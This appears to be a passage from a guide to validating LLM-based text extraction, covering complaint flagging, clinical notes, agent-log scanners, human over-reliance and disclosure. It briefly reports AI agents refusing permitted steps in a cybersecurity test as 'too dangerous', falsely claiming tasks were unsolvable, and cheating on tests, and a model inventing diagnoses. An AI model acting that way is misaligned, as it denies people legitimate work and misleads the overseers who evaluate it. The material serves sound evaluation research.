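| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% | 90% |
| After the text search | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% | 90% |
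| After the support check | 1,710 | 300 | 85% | 85.5% |

The pipeline now accepts 2,010 flags, almost exactly the true number of 2,000, but only because the 300 wrong flags happen to offset the 290 true cases that the model missed or the support check rejected. If only 200 complaints reported a double charge, the same pipeline would accept about 540. So the company can't use the number of accepted flags as its count of these complaints, even though the individual flags are now much better.

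The next table shows what a careful reader would find in each group of complaints.

| Group | Complaints | Errors to find | Hours to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 2,010 | 300 wrong flags | 8 |
| Rejected by the support check | 790 | 90 correct flags | 3 |
| Rejected by the text search | 200 | none | 1 |
| Never flagged | 7,000 | 200 missed cases | 28 |

If the company needs the individual flags to be right, people should read the accepted flags and the 790 that the support check rejected. This takes 11 hours and leaves only the 200 missed cases uncorrected. Finding all of those would take another 28 hours, but estimating their number from a random sample of 350 unflagged complaints is much quicker. The sample should contain about ten missed cases, giving an estimate of about 200 (95% interval 110 to 360).

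Lawyers use the same method when software helps them decide which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, calls it an elusion test in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. The lawyers draw a random sample of the documents they don't plan to review or hand over, and count how many are relevant.

Sampling only the unread documents can make recall look much higher than it is. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody has read the other 4 million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that only 225,000 of those marked relevant actually are, and that 300,000 of those marked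 irrelevant are relevant too. The correct recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

This problem also affects the complaints, but less severely. Someone who sampled only the unflagged complaints and assumed that all 2,010 accepted flags were right would estimate recall at 91% instead of 85.5%. The sample should therefore also include accepted and rejected flags.

### A full procedure for clinical notes

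In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) combined several checks on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They extracted substance use disorder diagnoses in 11 categories, such as alcohol and opioids, from 919,783 notes about 178,467 patients. They couldn't treat the department's diagnosis codes as the correct answers because clinicians often leave these diagnoses uncoded, partly to spare patients the stigma.

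1. The team chose a prompt using 923 notes that experts had annotated. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.90, while adding example notes lowered it slightly.
2. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read all the notes and produced 622,551 extractions.
3. Plausibility rules rejected any extraction that lacked a phrase such as "disorder" or "abuse", or that contained one such as "denies", "history" or "rule out". They removed 81,368 extractions, or 13.1%.
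4. A grounding check compared the meaning of each extraction with every stretch of the note of the same length, and rejected it if nothing was similar enough. It removed another 9,457, or 1.5%.
5. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, judged only the extractions that had no matching diagnosis code. These came from 80,006 notes.
6. A clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of those notes, chosen at random.
7. The team tested whether the extracted diagnoses predicted which patients later attended specialist addiction care.

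The rules did about nine tenths of the filtering. They are deliberately strict because a false diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, while a missed one leaves the existing codes unchanged. But they must also be removing some correct extractions. For example, "treat" and "mg" are forbidden phrases, so "opioid use disorder, treated with buprenorphine 8 mg" would fail. Mahbub and colleagues use the share of extractions removed to estimate the share that were wrong, so they count correct extractions that the rules removed as model errors.

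The grounding check rejected an unusually large share of the extractions for rare categories such as caffeine and inhalants. Most of the rejected extractions came from notes that contained little more than "consult completed", where the model had invented diagnoses for every substance.

Agreement with the diagnosis codes ranged from 75% for alcohol to 99.9% for inhalants. The inhalant figure is weak evidence because only 0.07% of patients had an inhalant code, so a model that never reported inhalants would have agreed almost as often.

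The judge and the psychologist agreed on 88% of the extractions without a code. On the 100 notes, the extractions had an F1 score of 0.82 against the judge's answers and 0.78 against the psychologist's, so the judge was slightly lenient. The psychologist saw the model's extraction before deciding, which may have raised the agreement. The model had extracted something from all 100 notes, so this review couldn't measure how many diagnoses the model missed in the 58% of notes where it extracted nothing.

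### Testing a feature against later outcomes

The outcome test needs no labels. The patients visited in January 2023, and 29% of them attended specialist addiction care between February and April. A simple statistical model predicted attendance with an AUC of 0.80 from the extractions, 0.76 from the codes and 0.84 from both. The extractions had an advantage in this comparison because they included words such as "severe", while each code was only a yes or no.

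For the 7,014 patients whose alcohol use disorder appeared in the notes but not in the codes, the extractions predicted attendance with an AUC of 0.67, close to the 0.70 in a comparison group. Mahbub and colleagues describe that group as 144,867 patients with both a code and a matching extraction. But by their figures only about 99,000 patients had an alcohol code, so the group probably also includes patients with neither.

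A feature can predict an outcome well and still be wrong about many individuals. Some of the model's errors came from phrases such as "heavy drinker" in notes that contained no diagnosis. Heavy drinkers are probably more likely than other patients to end up in addiction care, so these errors would barely lower the AUC. The test supports using the extractions to study groups of patients, but not using them to add a diagnosis to anyone's record.

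For the complaints, the natural outcome is a refund. Suppose the payments team refunds 70% of the customers who report a double charge and 2% of the others. Then it would refund 60% of the complaints with accepted flags, 8% of those with rejected flags and 4% of those with no flag. This would be good evidence that the checks mostly reject the right flags. But the payments team must not see the flags before deciding, because the flags could then cause the refunds they are supposed to predict.

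### Seven steps for analysing logs

The clinical team had codes and later outcomes to compare against. People who study the logs of AI agents usually have neither, so they rely more on reading samples. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect current practice from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. They illustrate each step with a cybersecurity test on which AI agents had scored surprisingly badly.

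1. *Define the purpose.* The team wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill explained the low scores.
2. *Prepare a database.* They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. *Explore the logs.* Reading some by hand showed that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous".
4. *Refine the question.* It became whether refusals explained the failures, and which signs of refusal to look for.
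5. *Develop a scanner*, which is any automatic method of detecting a pattern. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals in other words, so the team had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. *Validate the scanner* against human labels.
7. *Use the results*, for example by rerunning the refused tasks.

For the validation, Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample of transcripts from every category the scanner can assign, from successful and failed tasks, and from cases where the scanner was unsure. If the scanner reports only detections, people should also read transcripts in which it detected nothing. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and reading what it finds. For example, someone looking for agents that cheat by searching the internet could start with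 every transcript in which the agent used the internet. Labellers should ideally not know the scanner's answers or the result the researcher hopes for. Subjective features such as tone need several labellers.

They also recommend validating the whole setup again whenever the model changes, because another model may interpret the same prompt differently. If the company switches models for the complaints, it can run the new one on the complaints people have already labelled. It also needs some new labels, because the new model may flag kinds of complaints that are rare in the old sample.

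In the refusal example, the scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples. The team then found that some agents had given up while claiming the task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of refusal and compared the scanner with the validation set again. The 0.998 seems to apply to the old definition, and a fair test of the new one would need fresh transcripts. The guide lists how many samples to label as an open question.

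### What readers can judge without expertise

People with no special training can compare a claim with the evidence on the screen, but they find it much harder to apply a definition. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 members of the public to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what counted, although the rules were on every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to account for emissions from electricity.

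Anyone can tell whether a customer mentions two payments for one kettle. A payments specialist has to decide whether a temporary hold on a card counts as a payment, but she can settle this once by adding the answer to the definition with a few examples. In the clinical notes, a clinician probably has to read each difficult case to distinguish a current diagnosis from old text that a template copied forward.

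Some features are too subjective for untrained readers to judge reliably, even when all the evidence is visible. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, found that untrained readers agreed little with one another about qualities such as how soothing a reply was. Their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.27, compared with 0.40 to 0.80 for experts, though the study measured agreement with different statistics for the two groups.

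Unclear claims also waste experts' time. When Hwang and colleagues left out one system whose claims the experts found confusing, the experts' agreement with the LLM judge rose from 69% to 75%. It's worth rewriting a vague finding before asking anyone to check it.

### Readers who trust the model too much

Readers also make more mistakes when the display encourages them to agree. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw an AI-written explanation of each answer, one saw the three most relevant passages, and one had the whole article. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

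| | Explanation | Three passages | Whole article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 25 | 33 | 46 |
| Answers accepted | 86.5% | 64.7% | 71.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 80.8% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 19% | 26% |
| Right answers rejected | 2% | 16% | 9% |

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, but people who saw explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. The study probably exaggerates the danger of explanations in general, because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Even so, a tool that checks a model's work should show the source text before any argument for the answer. The whole article helped most with answers that were lists or summaries.

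Human review can also reduce recall. If the company's reviewers did as well as the group with three passages, they would remove about 240 of the 300 wrong flags, but also about 270 of the 1,710 correct ones. A double charge is easier to judge than most of the answers in this study, so reviewers would probably remove fewer correct flags than that. Still, a second person should look at a sample of the flags that reviewers reject.

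Links to sources help only if people open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a model. Participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 83% when it came with an explanation and 68% when it came with links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations increased people's trust even when chosen at random, and that people checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. A review screen should therefore display the cited passage itself.

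Most of these participants were crowdworkers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews 13 experiments and finds much weaker over-reliance, or none, when experts did a task from their own work. Money alone may not make people as careful, since a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

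Experts can still check the wrong thing. In *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025), 18 qualitative researchers analysed Reddit discussions with a tool that suggests codes and themes and discards any quotation it can't find in the source. They finished in about 33 minutes, while manual analysis typically takes seven to eight hours. But they focused on checking the tool's suggestions and rarely questioned their own assumptions. Their final themes matched the suggested ones completely, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that the researchers accepted them too easily. Nobody analysed the same discussions without the tool, so we can't tell which. One participant said she would spend about a week checking the output before using it in a real study. Sharma and colleagues warn that novices may trust fluent output too much, although they found no significant difference between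 novices and experts in groups of only six people each.

Someone who reviews a list of flagged complaints could easily do the same. She would decide whether each customer reports a double charge, but might never ask whether the definition is sensible or whether complaints are the right data for the question. She should answer both questions in writing before she opens the list.

Hiding the model's answer until the reader has decided also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) applied this idea to a dataset of results from scientific papers. People extracted every result first, GPT-4 then checked their work, and a person settled the disagreements. Having people read everything first loses most of the time a model saves, so for 10,000 complaints it makes sense only for the validation sample. For the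 rest, the company can measure over-trust by mixing 50 flags it knows are wrong into the reviewers' list and counting how many they accept.

### How much checking each use needs

| Use | What the company can accept unread | What a person should read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring | Flags that pass both automatic checks | About 30 accepted flags |
| Publishing a rate | Individual flags, if it corrects the count | Random samples of accepted, rejected and unflagged complaints |
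| Acting on one person's record | Nothing, unless a mistake is cheap and easy to reverse | The whole complaint and the payment record |

An analyst who is exploring a dataset only needs to know whether a theme deserves more work. Of 30 accepted flags, about 25 should be right. If fewer than 20 are, the checks are working much worse than she assumed, and she should rewrite the definition before going on. She shouldn't publish percentages at this stage.

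To publish a rate, she could read 100 accepted flags, 100 rejected ones and 350 unflagged complaints, which takes a little over two hours. If she found 85, 9 and 10 true cases, she would estimate

2,010 × 0.85 + 990 × 0.09 + 7,000 × 10/350 ≈ 2,000

give or take about 200. The 300 wrong flags can stay in the data, because the estimate allows for them.

An average error rate isn't good enough when the company acts on individual complaints, because 15% of the accepted flags would lead it to treat a customer wrongly. Whether reading pays depends on the cost of a mistake. If a flag is right with probability *p*, a reader catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, a wrong action costs *L* and reading costs *r*, then reading is worthwhile if

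(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *r*

With *p* = 0.85, *d* = 0.8 and a loss *L* of £40 for a wrong refund, reading saves an average of £4.80 per flag, so it is worthwhile even if each check costs 50p. For a diagnosis in a medical record or an accusation of fraud, *L* is so large that a qualified person should always read the evidence. The person affected should also be able to see it and object.

The payment record matters because a complaint shows only what the customer reports. It also helps the 290 customers whose complaints have no accepted flag, because the company can search its payments for two identical charges close together without relying on the language model.

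### What to disclose

A reader who sees only "20% of complaints report a double charge" can't tell whether anyone checked the figure. A short table would be enough:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | About 2,000 of 10,000 complaints (18% to 22%) report a double charge |
| Definition | The customer reports paying twice for one purchase; a temporary hold on a card doesn't count |
| Data | All complaints received this year; the model read every one |
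| Model | Exact version, prompt and date, plus the two other prompts that the analyst tried |
| Automatic checks | 3,000 flags; 200 failed the text search, 790 failed the support check |
| Human reading | Two customer-service staff read 550 complaints, sampled at random within each group, without seeing the flags |
| Estimated errors | 15% of accepted flags are wrong; about 290 true cases have no accepted flag |
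| Not checked | Whether the customers really paid twice |

CAISI gives similar details about its search for AI agents that cheat on tests. Three models review each transcript against a list of kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, and CAISI reports the detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Readers need to know the threshold because a different one would give a different count. They also need the error rate at that threshold, since a confidence of 5 out of 10 has no fixed meaning.

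The analyst should also explain how she chose any quotations that appear with the finding. A random draw from the accepted flags would give readers a fair impression of them, including the occasional wrong flag. If she picked the clearest examples instead, she should say so.
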